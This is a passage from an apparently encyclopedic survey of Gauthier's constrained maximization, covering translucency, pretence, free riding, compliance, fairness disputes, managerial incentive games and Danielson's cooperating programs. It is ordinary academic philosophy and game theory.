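When half the population are constrained maximizers, they do better than everyone else, by 1.30 to 1.20. They do worse, by 0.90 to 1.04, when only a tenth of the population are constrained maximizers, and they break even at one-third. People read one another equally well in both populations, and the payoffs for each outcome are the same, so whether constraint is the right disposition to adopt depends on how many other people have already adopted it.

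A constrained maximizer might be able to avoid the worst of these losses. When *r* is 0.1, she meets and recognizes another constrained maximizer in 8 per cent of her interactions, and a straightforward maximizer exploits her in 18 per cent. So when she cooperates, her partner does too only about 31 per cent of the time. By Gauthier's definition, she should cooperate only if this figure is above one-half. If she knows how rare constrained maximizers are, she will stop trusting her impressions of people and defect. But this does not help her when *r* is 0.25, because her partner then cooperates about 57 per cent of the time when she does, so she is right by her own standard to keep cooperating. She expects 1.05, which is more than she would get if nobody cooperated but less than the 1.10 that a straightforward maximizer expects.

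Gauthier acknowledged that the advantage of conditional cooperation depends on the share of cooperators and on how well people recognize one another. He thought that would-be cooperators should therefore get better at reading others and at making their own dispositions known. In *Morals by agreement* he added that if constraint seems not to pay because people can't tell who is sincere, the real irrationality is their failure to develop that ability. This advice is reasonable where cooperators are common. But where only a tenth of the population are constrained maximizers, *p*/*q* has to be above 11 for constraint to pay, so even with *p* at 0.9 a straightforward maximizer could fool them no more than about 8 per cent of the time. One person can learn to judge others better, but she can do little by herself to increase the share of cooperators.

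Gauthier's calculation also leaves out the case where one constrained maximizer mistakes another for a straightforward maximizer and defects, while the second correctly recognizes the first and cooperates. Franssen's *Constrained maximization reconsidered* adds this case and examines the limits on the values that the measures of translucency, *p* and *q*, can take. There must be some limits, because both measures depend on how well the same people judge others.

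A simple model shows what difference this makes. Suppose a constrained maximizer judges anyone she meets correctly with probability *a*, and cooperates with those she takes to be constrained maximizers. When she meets one, she gets 2 if both judge correctly, 3 if only she is wrong, 0 if only her partner is wrong and 1 if both are wrong. This averages 1 + *a*. When she meets a straightforward maximizer, she gets 1 if she sees through him and 0 if she doesn't, which averages *a*. Over the whole population she expects *r* + *a*, while a straightforward maximizer expects 1 + 2*r*(1 − *a*). Constraint pays when:

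*r*(2*a* − 1) > 1 − *a*

For constraint to be the better choice, *a* has to be above two-thirds if everyone else is a constrained maximizer, the same figure as in the farmers' case. It has to be above three-quarters if half of them are, and above about 92 per cent if a tenth are. The accidents make constraint look a little better than in Gauthier's formula, because when one constrained maximizer gets 3 and the other gets 0, they have more in total than if both had defected. But the share of constrained maximizers matters as much as before.

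Franssen did not think such improvements were enough. He argued that the reasoning applies only to a single actor who enters a population whose members follow fixed rules rather than choosing rationally.

### Pretending to be a cooperator

If constrained maximizers do well because other people trust them, it would seem even better to win that trust while remaining a straightforward maximizer. A successful pretender would get 3 where a sincere cooperator gets 2. In the population where half are constrained maximizers, a constrained maximizer expects 1.30. A pretender who fools constrained maximizers with probability *f* expects 1 + 2(0.5)*f* = 1 + *f*, so he need only fool them more than 30 per cent of the time to do better. Ordinary straightforward maximizers in that population already fool them 20 per cent of the time.

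Gauthier replied that people may be unable to keep up the pretence, because others might be too good at detecting it or the psychological strain might be too great. Becoming a cooperator could then be the best way to get the benefits of being one, and a person who does so may be unable to go back to being dishonest when it would suit her. As Koons (1994) points out, the argument depends on the claim that, among translucent people, someone is more likely to pass for a constrained maximizer if she really is one.

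That claim is plausible, but it isn't enough, because sincere people have to be much more likely than pretenders to win trust. In the example, constrained maximizers recognize each other 80 per cent of the time, and a pretender needs to succeed only 30 per cent of the time to do as well as they do. To try to find out whether real people can tell the difference that reliably, experimenters have measured how well people recognize cooperators. Gauthier allowed that pretence could be the rational policy in some circumstances, and said only that no one had shown, or could show, that it must be the best policy in all of them. This fairly answers a critic who says that rational people would always pretend, but it also means that Gauthier's case for constraint does not apply to a gifted liar.

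A straightforward maximizer whose disposition others can only partly detect also has a reason to improve his disguise, just as cooperators have a reason to improve their judgement. If straightforward maximizers in the half-and-half population learned to fool people 40 per cent of the time and *p* stayed at 0.8, their expected utility would be 1.40, compared with 1.20 for constrained maximizers.

### Maximizers whose plans may leak

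In Gauthier's argument, other people respond to an agent's character, and once they have judged it, nothing she does changes what they do. Game theorists usually assume that players are opaque, meaning that if one switched acts, the others would still do what they were going to do. Since Gauthier wrote, some have dropped this assumption and studied players who worry that others might notice a change of plan in time to respond. Halpern and Pass (2013) did so in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, where each player has beliefs about what the others will do if she sticks to her plan and what they would do if she switched. She is rational if she expects to do at least as well by sticking to her plan as by switching, given how she thinks the others would react.

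Halpern and Pass give the example of two firms, each of which can sue the other. A firm gains 1 by suing and loses 20 if its rival sues. Whatever its rival does, each firm does better by suing, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. But each has to discuss the decision with its board, and word may get out. If a firm thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival would hear of a plan to sue and would sue in return, then suing brings a gain of 1 and an expected loss of 2. A firm that otherwise expects not to be sued therefore has no reason to sue. Halpern and Pass remark that it could be good for two countries to spy on each other.

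Cooperation can be rational in the farmers' game even though defection dominates it. The dominance argument compares cooperating and defecting while holding the other player's act fixed, but a translucent player may not believe that it would stay fixed. Halpern and Pass found that an act is rational on some set of beliefs unless its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some alternative. The best result of cooperating is 2 and the worst result of defecting is 1, so cooperation can be rational for a player with suitable beliefs.

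This test is weak, but it rules some things out. In another of their games, two players each name a whole number up to some limit. Both receive the lower number, and a player who names the higher one gets an extra 0.5. A player who names 1 gets only 1, while any other number guarantees her at least 1.5, so she never names 1. If both players know this, the same reasoning rules out 2, and so on until only the highest number is left.

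Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, worked out when a player of this sort would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. She intends to cooperate and thinks that the other player will cooperate with probability *β*. She also thinks that, if she decided to defect instead, he would notice with probability *α* and defect too. In the farmers' payoffs, cooperating is worth 2*β* to her. If she switches to defecting, he cooperates only if he was going to and doesn't notice the change, which has probability *β*(1 − *α*). Switching is therefore worth:

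1 + 2*β*(1 − *α*)

Cooperating is better when *αβ* is above one-half. If she is 80 per cent sure that he means to cooperate, cooperating is better only if she thinks it more than 62.5 per cent likely that he would notice her change of mind. In general, if cooperating lowers a player's payoff by *c* and raises the other player's by *b*, it is better when *αβb* > *c*.

A player who cooperates for this reason is still a straightforward maximizer, because she thinks she would lose more than she would gain by defecting. Her choice can influence his by leaking, so she isn't mistakenly treating two independent decisions as one. Her belief may be false, though. Most laboratory experiments pair strangers who play anonymously over computers and can't see each other's faces. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring to the laboratory beliefs they formed in everyday life, where others often can tell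 whether someone intends to defect. They cite experiments by Thomas Gilovich and colleagues in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies.

Capraro and Halpern's model fits several findings about how people play. People cooperate more in the Prisoner's Dilemma when cooperation brings larger benefits or costs less. In experiments where players pay into a shared pot, they contribute more when the group is larger, which the model predicts because more people might notice a defection and stop contributing. But a model by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which players care about total welfare and the worst-off player, fits the same findings. Capraro and Halpern say that several factors probably contribute to cooperation, and that experimenters have yet to establish whether people believe they are translucent and what value *α* takes.

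One experiment separates the fear of revealing one's intentions from a simple wish to cooperate. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky found that 63 per cent of people defected in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma when they didn't know what the other player had chosen, and about 90 per cent when they did. Capraro and Halpern's model predicts a difference of this kind, because a player who knows that the other has already chosen has no reason to worry about what the other might notice. The early farmer is in that position at harvest time, since her neighbour has already spent his week in her field and can't take it back if he sees that she has changed her mind. A translucent maximizer would leave him to harvest alone, while a constrained maximizer would help him.

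## Why can adopting the cooperative disposition fail to maximize utility?

Gauthier's calculations use the same share of constrained maximizers, *r*, for both dispositions because his agent takes other people's dispositions as fixed when she chooses her own. Sobel asked what follows if the agent thinks that some of those dispositions depend on hers. A farmer who moves into a valley and becomes known for returning help might set an example for her neighbours, or she might lead one or two of them to think that cheating has become worthwhile.

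Either possibility can change which disposition is better. Suppose again that constrained maximizers recognize each other 80 per cent of the time and that a straightforward maximizer exploits them 20 per cent of the time. If half the population are constrained whatever she does (*r* = 0.5), constraint is worth 1.30 to her and straightforward maximization 1.20. But if her becoming constrained would tempt some of the others to become straightforward maximizers, lowering *r* to 0.3, constraint is worth only 1 + 0.3(0.8) − 0.7(0.2) = 1.10, while remaining a straightforward maximizer is still worth 1.20. Her influence on others can also make constraint the better choice. If *r* is fixed at 0.25, straightforward maximization is worth 1.10 and constraint 1.05, but if her example would raise *r* to 0.35, constraint is worth 1.15.

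Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, argued that an agent's choice of a disposition can be parametric, meaning that she can treat other people's behaviour as fixed, even though the disposition is for strategic situations. The disposition affects how she will deal with other people, but she need not be dealing with them when she chooses it. This works if other people's dispositions are fixed. But if they will adjust to hers, the choice is strategic even if she makes it alone. Franssen concluded that when two rational agents face each other, both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

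Sobel's question doesn't undermine Gauthier's argument for transparent agents in a two-person dilemma, as long as they have only two dispositions to choose from. A straightforward maximizer gets 1 from everybody even if *r* changes, and a constrained maximizer never gets less than that. The argument can fail in a dilemma with three people.

### Row, Column and Level

Sobel described a Prisoner's Dilemma with three transparent players. Row and Column are constrained maximizers and Level is a straightforward maximizer. If all three defect, Row gets 2. If he and Column cooperate while Level defects, he gets 3. A player who cooperates alone gets 1. One simple set of payoffs that fits these numbers gives everyone 2 to start with, and has each cooperator lose 1 and add 2 to what each of the other players gets:

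| | Both others cooperate | One other cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| **Defect** | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Defecting is always worth 1 more than cooperating. Row can see that Level will defect, but he expects Column to cooperate, in which case cooperating would give him 3. That is more than the 2 he would get if nobody cooperated, so his rule has him cooperate. If he were a straightforward maximizer, he would defect, hoping for 4. Column would foresee this and, by her own rule, defect too, since cooperating alone would give her 1 rather than 2. Constraint therefore gives Row 3 instead of 2, and the same reasoning applies to Column.

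On these payoffs, Row and Column get more than 2 by cooperating whether or not Level joins in, so they cooperate either way. Level gets 6 as a straightforward maximizer but would get 5 as a constrained one.

Gauthier discussed two arguments about transparent agents, the Foole's and his own. He rejected the Foole's because it uses the same probability of cooperation for both dispositions. But for Level the probability is the same, so the Foole's reasoning is sound. Sobel therefore held that a less ambitious version of that argument can be good for agents with the right probabilities and values. Gauthier's argument is good for Row and Column, but neither argument shows which disposition is best for all transparent agents, though each was meant to.

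Level doesn't have to start as a straightforward maximizer. Sobel remarked that he could have drawn most of his conclusions from a case in which all three are constrained maximizers and cooperate. Each then gets 5, and any one of them would get 6 by becoming a straightforward maximizer while the others stayed as they were. Once one of them has changed, the other two would do worse by changing too.

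Dean defended constraint partly by arguing that its awkward cases arise only when someone wrongly predicts what another person will do, whereas straightforward maximization harms even perfectly perceptive people. That seems right about two people who can read each other, but it is wrong about Level. Everyone in his case judges the others correctly, and he profits from being unconstrained even though they know that he is.

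Gauthier's natural reply is that cooperators should exclude Level. In a passage Esmaeili quotes, he says that other people would not admit straightforward maximizers as parties to their agreements. He also claims that if cooperators failed to exclude them, the arrangements would be ineffective and leave no benefits to share. The three-person case refutes this claim, because Row and Column share benefits with Level and are still better off than if nobody cooperated. Sobel's *Must Constrained Maximizers Be Uncharitable?* (1996) adds that Gauthier's official definition does not require constrained maximizers to exclude anyone.

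The definition could be changed so that Row and Column cooperate only when nobody is free-riding. Level would then get 2 as a straightforward maximizer and 5 as a constrained one, and constraint would be best for all three. But if Level remained a straightforward maximizer, Row and Column would get 2 each instead of the 3 they could have had by tolerating his free-riding. Someone who takes Level's disposition as fixed, as Gauthier recommended, therefore does better with the tolerant rule. The strict rule is worth adopting only if Level is likely to respond to it, and in that case dispositions are not fixed.

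Free riding is a more serious problem when cooperators can't exclude others from the benefit. Two farmers who help each other harvest can refuse to help a third without losing anything. But if they work together to keep a river from flooding the valley, they can't protect their own land without protecting his.

### Waiting for the other to start

Constrained maximizers may also miss the benefits of cooperating with one another. Sobel suspected in 1975 that they might wait for one another, and thought that this "after you mechanism" could make it pointless for them to agree on anything, even on locking themselves into their way of thinking. Richmond Campbell raised the same difficulty about the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1988. *No Place to Hide* (1996) discusses Campbell's and Danielson's solutions to this difficulty, which it calls Gauthier's coherence problem.

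Two constrained maximizers will both cooperate if they both expect cooperation, and both defect if they both expect defection. In either case, their expectations are correct. Each can read the other's disposition perfectly and still not know which outcome will occur, because their dispositions are consistent with either one. In effect, they have turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into Hi-Lo, where each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

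Two constrained maximizers who never start get 1 each, the same as they would have got as straightforward maximizers, so they have lost only whatever utility they gave up to change their characters. If only one of them starts, she does worse and gets 0.

Real people probably have less trouble. A custom or an encouraging remark is enough to raise each person's confidence above one-half, and following the rule then leads them to adopt the cooperative disposition. The problem is still embarrassing for Gauthier, since his argument was simplest for fully informed, transparent agents.

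In Hume's story the problem doesn't arise, because the farmers act in turn, and a constrained early farmer can see that her neighbour has already cooperated. Taking turns is therefore an easy solution where the situation allows it. People who have to act at the same moment, or who haven't settled who goes first, need some other reason to expect cooperation. A constrained maximizer could resolve to cooperate whenever she is in doubt, but a partner who is not a constrained maximizer would then exploit her, which her condition about expectations was meant to prevent.

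In 1991 Sobel argued for the stronger conclusion that some dilemmas that real people and straightforward maximizers could face are impossible for constrained maximizers. People who saw such a dilemma coming could not prepare for it by becoming constrained. The farmers' table shows how a constrained maximizer's rule can limit what she can expect. Suppose that each player is 60 per cent sure that the other will cooperate. Both rules then call for cooperation, and if the players know each other's rules and expectations, each can work this out, so neither can remain only 60 per cent sure. This is harmless here, because they become certain and cooperate. But it means that one cannot replace two moderately hopeful people in a dilemma with well-informed constrained maximizers and assume that everything else stays the same.

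### More than one good plan

A constrained maximizer cooperates by playing her part in a joint plan, so she needs to know what her part is. MacIntosh describes two cases in which Sobel thought she would not know.

In the first of these, exploiting the other player is worth 100, joint cooperation 3, joint defection 2 and being exploited 1. The players would do best to toss a single coin to settle who exploits whom, which is worth (100 + 1)/2 = 50.5 to each. This is also the fair bargain, and Gauthier's constrained maximizer insists on getting nearly as much as a fair bargain would give her, so she won't settle for the 3 from joint cooperation. But the coin plan doesn't assign her a definite act until someone has tossed the coin. Without a toss whose result both accept, two constrained maximizers defect and get 2 each, as straightforward maximizers would. Sobel therefore suggested the further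 condition that a constrained maximizer should cooperate only if the plan assigns everyone a definite act, either by itself or through a lottery that someone has run.

MacIntosh answered on Gauthier's behalf that the players should use the best plan they can carry out. If they have no shared coin but each has her own, each can flip hers to decide whether to defect. All four outcomes are then equally likely, so each player's expected utility is (100 + 3 + 2 + 1)/4 = 26.5. If they have no coins, they should cooperate and get 3 each. Nobody has a fair claim to 50.5 if there is no way to provide it. This amendment seems sensible, but the players must now agree on which lotteries are available before they can agree on what is fair.

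The shared coin creates another difficulty. Before the toss, a constrained maximizer expects 50.5 from the plan, so she is glad to take part. After losing the toss, she expects 1 from keeping to it, which is less than the 2 she would get if nobody cooperated. If she applies Gauthier's test again now, she no longer has to keep to the plan, and a partner who foresees this has no reason to accept the toss. So Gauthier needs her to apply the test only once, when she joins the plan, and to stand by the result, but his definition does not clearly require this.

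In MacIntosh's other case, the players have two good plans and disagree about which is better. One plan gives Row 3 and Column 2, the other gives Row 2 and Column 3, and if they don't match, both get 0. Each is willing to follow either plan, but that doesn't determine which one they follow. Each might act first on her favourite so that the other has to follow, but if both do this they get 0. If each tosses her own coin, they match half the time and expect 1.25 each, less than either would get by giving in to the other. MacIntosh pointed out that both would gain if one of them were known to be incapable of compromise, because the other would then give way and get 2. If both were incapable of compromise, however, each would get 0.

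Sobel had a Hobbesian sovereign in mind as the alternative, but the two players may be just as unable to agree on a sovereign as on a plan. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks such cases favour Hobbes over Gauthier, though it does not help the players reach agreement.

In practice people often settle on whichever plan stands out, known as a focal point. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, recalls that in 1975 Gauthier thought rational players could find focal points without departing from conventional principles of individual choice. The economist Thomas Schelling and the philosopher D. H. Hodgson had denied this. Sugden argues that constrained maximization, which does depart from those principles, has much in common with Schelling's and Hodgson's accounts. If he is right, someone who accepts constrained maximization has little reason to object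 to the reasoning that would let constrained maximizers choose the plan that stands out.

### Accepting poor terms

Suppose that constrained maximizers do start cooperating, and that cooperation produces a gain of 2 units, which the parties can divide as they like. Each has 1 unit without cooperating and would have 2 after an equal split. A farmer who will settle for 1.1 gets only 1.1 from a shrewd neighbour, who can exploit her without breaking any agreement.

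Gauthier called such a person broadly compliant, because she will cooperate on any terms that leave her better off than general non-cooperation. A narrowly compliant person cooperates only on terms that are nearly fair and optimal. Gauthier recommended narrow compliance and, as Esmaeili notes, meant his constrained maximizers to be narrow compliers. If the neighbour knows that a narrow complier will refuse 1.1, he does better to offer her an equal split and get 2 than to hold out and get 1.

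This is a good argument, but Gauthier lets other people's dispositions respond to the agent's when he compares narrow with broad compliance. The neighbour makes stingy offers because the farmer is broadly compliant, and would stop if she were not. Gauthier held other people's dispositions fixed when he compared constrained with straightforward maximizers.

Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman attacked the second comparison, and Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, restated their objection with a series of games. In a large population, one person's switch from broad to narrow compliance will hardly affect how many people demand more than their share. She will therefore lose the chance to deal with the greedy and get almost nothing in return. In one of Koons's games there are three players, each of whom can be narrow, broad or greedy. The third player's payoff depends on the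 other two as follows:

| The other two players | Third player demands the lion's share | Third player accepts a fair share |
|---|---|---|
| Both narrow | 0 | 5 |
| One narrow, one broad | 4 | 5 |
| Both broad | 6 | 5 |

One narrow complier is enough to make greed unprofitable, so the other player can be broad and still get fair terms. If the third player is greedy anyway, a broad player gets 3 and a narrow one gets 2. A player therefore never does worse by being broad, and sometimes does better, taking the others' dispositions as given. But if both players reason this way, the third has reason to become greedy, and they get 3 each instead of 5. Koons found that with a fourth player, the choice between narrow and broad can itself become a Prisoner's Dilemma.

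The objection depends on whether greedy people are committed to their demands. Koons's greedy players are committed, and would rather have no deal than a fair one. A greedy person who isn't committed will offer a narrow complier an equal split once he sees that she won't take less. Suppose that a fraction *k* of greedy people are committed. A narrow complier gets 1 from these and 2 from the rest, so her expected payoff is 2 − *k*, while a broad complier gets 1.1 from all of them. Narrow compliance is better unless at least 90 per cent of greedy people are committed. If greedy people offered 1.5 instead of 1.1, narrow compliance would be better only if fewer than half were committed. Gauthier therefore has a stronger reply to Kraus and Coleman than Koons's game suggests, at least where people make their offers one at a time and can see whom they are dealing with.

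Koons's own solution is to punish the broad compliers too. A recursively narrow agent insists on fair terms and deals only with people who are also recursively narrow. Koons avoids circularity by building up the definition in levels. Level 0 is ordinary narrow compliance. Someone at level 1 accepts only fair terms and deals only with people at level 0, someone at level 2 deals only with people at level 1, and so on. A recursively narrow agent satisfies the condition at every level. Koons thinks Danielson's reciprocal cooperator corresponds to level 1.

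If all three players are recursively narrow, each gets 5, and one who became broad would get 0 because the others would refuse to deal with her. This stops the drift towards broad compliance. But a recursively narrow agent playing with two broad compliers also gets 0, while an ordinary narrow complier in her place would get 5. The disposition is therefore worth having only where enough other people already have it. It also requires her to know a great deal about her partners, including whom they are willing to deal with. And since Koons's conditions specify only when she must refuse, they give two such agents no new reason to expect each other to begin cooperating.

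### Different ideas of fairness

A narrow complier refuses unfair terms, so it matters what she thinks is fair. Koons gave an example with two conceptions of fairness, N1 and N2:

| | Column insists on N1 | Column insists on N2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row insists on N1** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row insists on N2** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If Row sincerely holds N1 and Column sincerely holds N2, they make no deal and both get 0. Two people who cared less about fairness would have accepted either division and been better off.

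Gauthier could point out that he asked only for terms that are *nearly* fair, which helps when the disagreement is small. Suppose two people are dividing a gain of 2 and each thinks her own fair share is 1.2. They can't both get 1.2, but they can agree on an equal split if each will accept 0.2 less. However, if others learn that one of them will accept 1.0, they have no reason to offer her more. Her flexibility lets her make deals with people who disagree with her about what is fair, but it also exposes her again to some of the exploitation that narrow compliance was meant to prevent.

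Koons treats the choice of a conception of fairness as a coordination problem, which societies mostly solve by precedent. He borrows Hume's example of rowers who keep to whatever stroke they found by trial and error. A settled conception of fairness tends to last, however arbitrary it looks from outside, because anyone who insists on a different one loses partners. On this view, narrow compliance can work well within a society but badly between people from different societies.

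Gauthier's more ambitious answer was that rational bargainers would all accept minimax relative concession. Applying this formula requires a starting point for each person, and even people who accept the formula can disagree about what that is. It could be what she would get in a Hobbesian state of nature, where people may use force, or in a Lockean one, where they may not. A strong but unproductive person will prefer the Hobbesian starting point.

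Bargainers can also disagree about who the parties are. In another of Koons's examples, three people can choose an equal plan that pays 2 each or an unequal plan that pays the first two people 3 each and the third 1.5. If they bargain separately, each starts from 0 and can claim at most 4, so the equal plan gives everyone half of what they could claim. If the first two have already formed a partnership that is worth 1 to each of them without the third person, they each start from 1 and can claim at most 5. The equal plan then gives them only (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 1/4 of their possible gain, while the unequal plan gives them 1/2 and the third person 1.5/4 = 3/8. The formula selects the plan whose smallest fraction is largest, so the partnership changes its choice from the equal plan to the unequal one. The partners can honestly think that their partnership should make this difference, and the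 third person can honestly disagree.

### Keeping agreements until cheating pays very well

All of this assumes that an agent who gives up straightforward maximization will become some kind of constrained maximizer. Dean follows Gauthier in comparing only two policies, but mentions that David Copp, Holly Smith and Peter Danielson had each raised problems with doing so. Copp's rival disposition is reserved maximization, in which an agent keeps her agreements like a constrained maximizer, except when cheating would be very profitable.

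Suppose that exploiting a partner is worth 3 on 95 per cent of occasions and 20 on the other 5 per cent, with the other payoffs unchanged. Suppose also that her partners are constrained maximizers who can read her disposition perfectly but can't tell which occasions are the valuable ones. A partner who cooperates with her gets 2 on ordinary occasions and 0 when she cheats, so he expects 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. This is well above the 1 he would get if nobody cooperated, and his rule has him cooperate. The reserved maximizer expects:

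0.95(2) + 0.05(20) = 2.9

A constrained maximizer in her place would get 2. So reserved maximization can be better even for a transparent agent, and she doesn't need to deceive anyone about her character.

The result changes if her partners can also recognize the valuable occasions. They will defect on those occasions, and she will get 1 instead of the 2 that a constrained maximizer would get. Her expected utility falls to 1.95, slightly below 2. The result therefore depends on how well other people can read the situation, which Gauthier's measures of translucency leave out.

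Gauthier could also reply that people who can choose their partners will prefer someone who never cheats, because they can expect 2 from her and only 1.9 from a reserved maximizer. This is an advantage where trustworthy partners are plentiful. But a reserved maximizer expects 2.9 for herself, so she has room to offer better terms than her rival. A narrow complier also has no obvious reason to turn her down, because 1.9 is close to the fair share of 2.

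*A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) describes a different exception. Its agent is a conditional cooperator who defects only when doing so will not make others less likely to cooperate. She considers how people will react, whereas a reserved maximizer considers the size of the prize. She would defect in Level's position and cooperate in Row's, which is the better choice of disposition in both cases. She does less well in Hume's valley if she is the early farmer. Once her neighbour has finished his week in her field, refusing to help him can't make him less likely to have helped her. She is about to leave for Florida, so refusing won't affect anyone's later cooperation either. She would therefore refuse, and because her neighbour knows this, he doesn't help her in the first place.

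## What happens when everyone chooses a disposition?

If each person's disposition may depend on everyone else's, choosing one is a move in a game. In this disposition game, each player adopts a disposition, and the payoffs depend on how those dispositions interact. Since the 1980s, economists have studied a game of this kind in which the owners of competing firms choose dispositions by deciding how to pay their managers.

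### Owners and managers

Suppose two firms make the same product and each decides how much to produce. The price falls as total output rises, and the margin on each unit (price minus unit cost) is 30 minus the firms' combined output. If the firms produce *x* and *y*, the first earns *x*(30 − *x* − *y*), and its most profitable output is (30 − *y*)/2. When both managers maximize profit, each firm makes 10 units, the margin is 10 and each owner earns 100.

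John Vickers pointed out in 1985 that an owner could earn more by hiring a manager who doesn't maximize profit. Two years later, Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd analysed owners who pay their managers partly for profit and partly for sales. In the example, suppose an owner adds a bonus of 6 for every unit sold and cuts her manager's basic salary to match, so that the bonus costs her nothing overall. He now acts as if the margin were 6 higher, and his best output is (36 − *y*)/2. The rival manager knows about the bonus, expects more output and cuts his own. They end up making 14 and 8 units, with a margin of 8. The owners' profits are:

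| | Second owner pays no bonus | Second owner pays the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| **First owner pays no bonus** | 100, 100 | 64, 112 |
| **First owner pays the bonus** | 112, 64 | 72, 72 |

Each owner earns more by paying the bonus, whatever the other does, but when both pay it, each earns 72 instead of 100. The choice of pay schemes is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma, and only the customers gain. The problem remains if owners can choose any bonus. The best reply to a rival's bonus of *b* is (30 − *b*)/4, so when both pay 6, neither can earn more by changing the bonus.

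The bonus works like the early farmer's disposition to return help. Against a rival who makes 8 units, the most profitable output is 11, which would earn 121. The manager makes 14 and earns 112, but the rival would not have cut back to 8 if he had expected 11. The bonus also works only if the rival knows about it. If the owner keeps it secret, the rival goes on making 10 units, her manager makes 13, and her profit falls to 91. The owner would do best to announce the bonus and then secretly withdraw it, but a rival who suspects this has no reason to react to the announcement.

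When firms compete on price, an owner gains by biasing her manager against sales instead. Suppose two shops have no costs, and each sells 10 units, plus one for every dollar its price is below the other's or minus one for every dollar above. Profit-maximizing managers each charge $10 and earn $100. A bonus for sales would lead a manager to cut his price, and his rival would cut hers in reply. The owner should instead charge him, say, $6 for every unit he sells and raise his salary to make up for it. He then sets a price of $14 and the rival raises hers to $12, so his owner earns $112 and the rival's owner $144. If both owners do this, both shops charge $16 and each earns $160. Again each owner does better by biasing her manager whatever the other does, but this time both owners gain, because customers pay higher prices.

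The difference depends on how a rival responds. When firms choose quantities, an owner gains by making her firm aggressive, because a competitor that expects it to produce more does best to produce less. She gains by making it accommodating when firms choose prices, since a competitor that expects it to charge more does best to raise its own price too. Fershtman and Judd found the same reversal, with owners rewarding sales in the first case and penalizing them in the second. Every owner chooses sensibly in both cases, but whether they all end up better or worse off depends on whether their managers compete on quantity or price.

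### Strategies about strategies

The managers' dispositions are simple because each manager just cares about sales to some extent. But a conditional cooperator's disposition refers to other people's dispositions, which may refer to hers. This can make it unclear what anyone will do. For example, if Row's policy is to do the same as Column and Column's policy is to do the opposite of Row, no pair of acts satisfies both policies.

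Nigel Howard, who according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy was probably the first to study such strategies systematically, avoided this problem by arranging games, which he called metagames, in levels. The lowest level is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. On the next level, Row still chooses an act, but Column chooses a policy for responding to it: always cooperate, always defect, imitate Row, or do the opposite. In the only equilibrium, both still defect. On the level after that, Row chooses a policy that responds to Column's policy. Column has four policies and Row can cooperate or defect against each, so Row has 2^4 = 16 policies.

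When both players choose dispositions, cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Suppose Column imitates, and Row cooperates with an imitator and defects against anyone else. Column gets 2. If she switched to always defecting, she would get 1. If she switched to either of the other two policies, she would cooperate while Row defected, and get 0. Row can't gain by switching either, because if he defected, an imitator would defect too, and he would get 1.

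Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, so players at this level still need a reason to expect the better outcome. According to the encyclopedia, Howard's scheme doesn't determine which level they play at or which player imitates the other, and it is unclear why anyone should expect a player to carry out a policy she would gain by ignoring. The number of policies also soon becomes unmanageable. In *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, Philipps (1994) counted 2 possible rules at the lowest level of reflection, then 4, 16 and 65,536 at the next three.

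### Danielson's programs

Peter Danielson treated a disposition as a computer program that other programs can read and run. A program does what its code specifies, so it can't go back on its policy. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), he entered programs in a tournament of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, and found that moral programs did better than amoral ones. Each encounter was a single game between programs that could recognize each other, so the moral programs' success did not depend on repeated play.

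The best-known result concerns a program that Danielson called a reciprocal cooperator, which cooperates only with those whose cooperation depends on its own. A constrained maximizer also cooperates with people who would cooperate whatever she did, but Danielson saw no reason to cooperate with them. Philipps compares the two to merchants. The constrained maximizer always sells at a fair price, while the reciprocal cooperator does so only for customers who bargain.

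With the farmers' payoffs, and if everyone can read everyone else, each disposition on the left gets the following against each opponent:

| | Unconditional cooperator | Straightforward maximizer | Constrained maximizer | Reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Straightforward maximizer** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Constrained maximizer** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
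| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

No disposition does better than reciprocal cooperation against any of these opponents. It does better than constrained maximization only against unconditional cooperators, so its advantage in a mixed population equals the proportion of unconditional cooperators. If they make up 30 per cent, a reciprocal cooperator expects 0.3 more than a constrained maximizer.

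Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator is a "moral monster". Danielson answered that constrained maximizers protect unconditional cooperators, whom straightforward maximizers can exploit if they become common over time. Philipps illustrates the argument with a farmer who kills the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes. Under the payoffs in the table, everyone in a population of constrained maximizers and unconditional cooperators gets 2, so unconditional cooperators can become more common by chance. If their share is *u*, a straightforward maximizer who arrives gets 3*u* + 1(1 − *u*) = 1 + 2*u*, which is more than 2 once *u* is above one-half. This can't happen among reciprocal cooperators, because unconditional cooperators get 0 from each of them and never spread.

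Philipps found the argument realistic but its moral appalling, because applied to people it would mean getting rid of the weak so that the wicked have nobody to exploit. He also doubted that reciprocal cooperation is always more rational, since bargaining takes time. He cited Max Weber's observation that American department stores prospered because customers could rely on a low price without haggling.

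Two reciprocal cooperators may also have trouble with each other. Each cooperates only if the other's cooperation is conditional in the right way, and on Philipps's analysis their rules don't determine the outcome. Neither can safely go first, since the other is known to exploit anyone who cooperates unconditionally. Philipps suggests that two players with the same rule should cooperate whenever the rule doesn't determine what to do. Danielson wrote approximate versions of both constrained maximization and reciprocal cooperation that cooperate with their own copies, although some pairings still loop endlessly without either program reaching a move.

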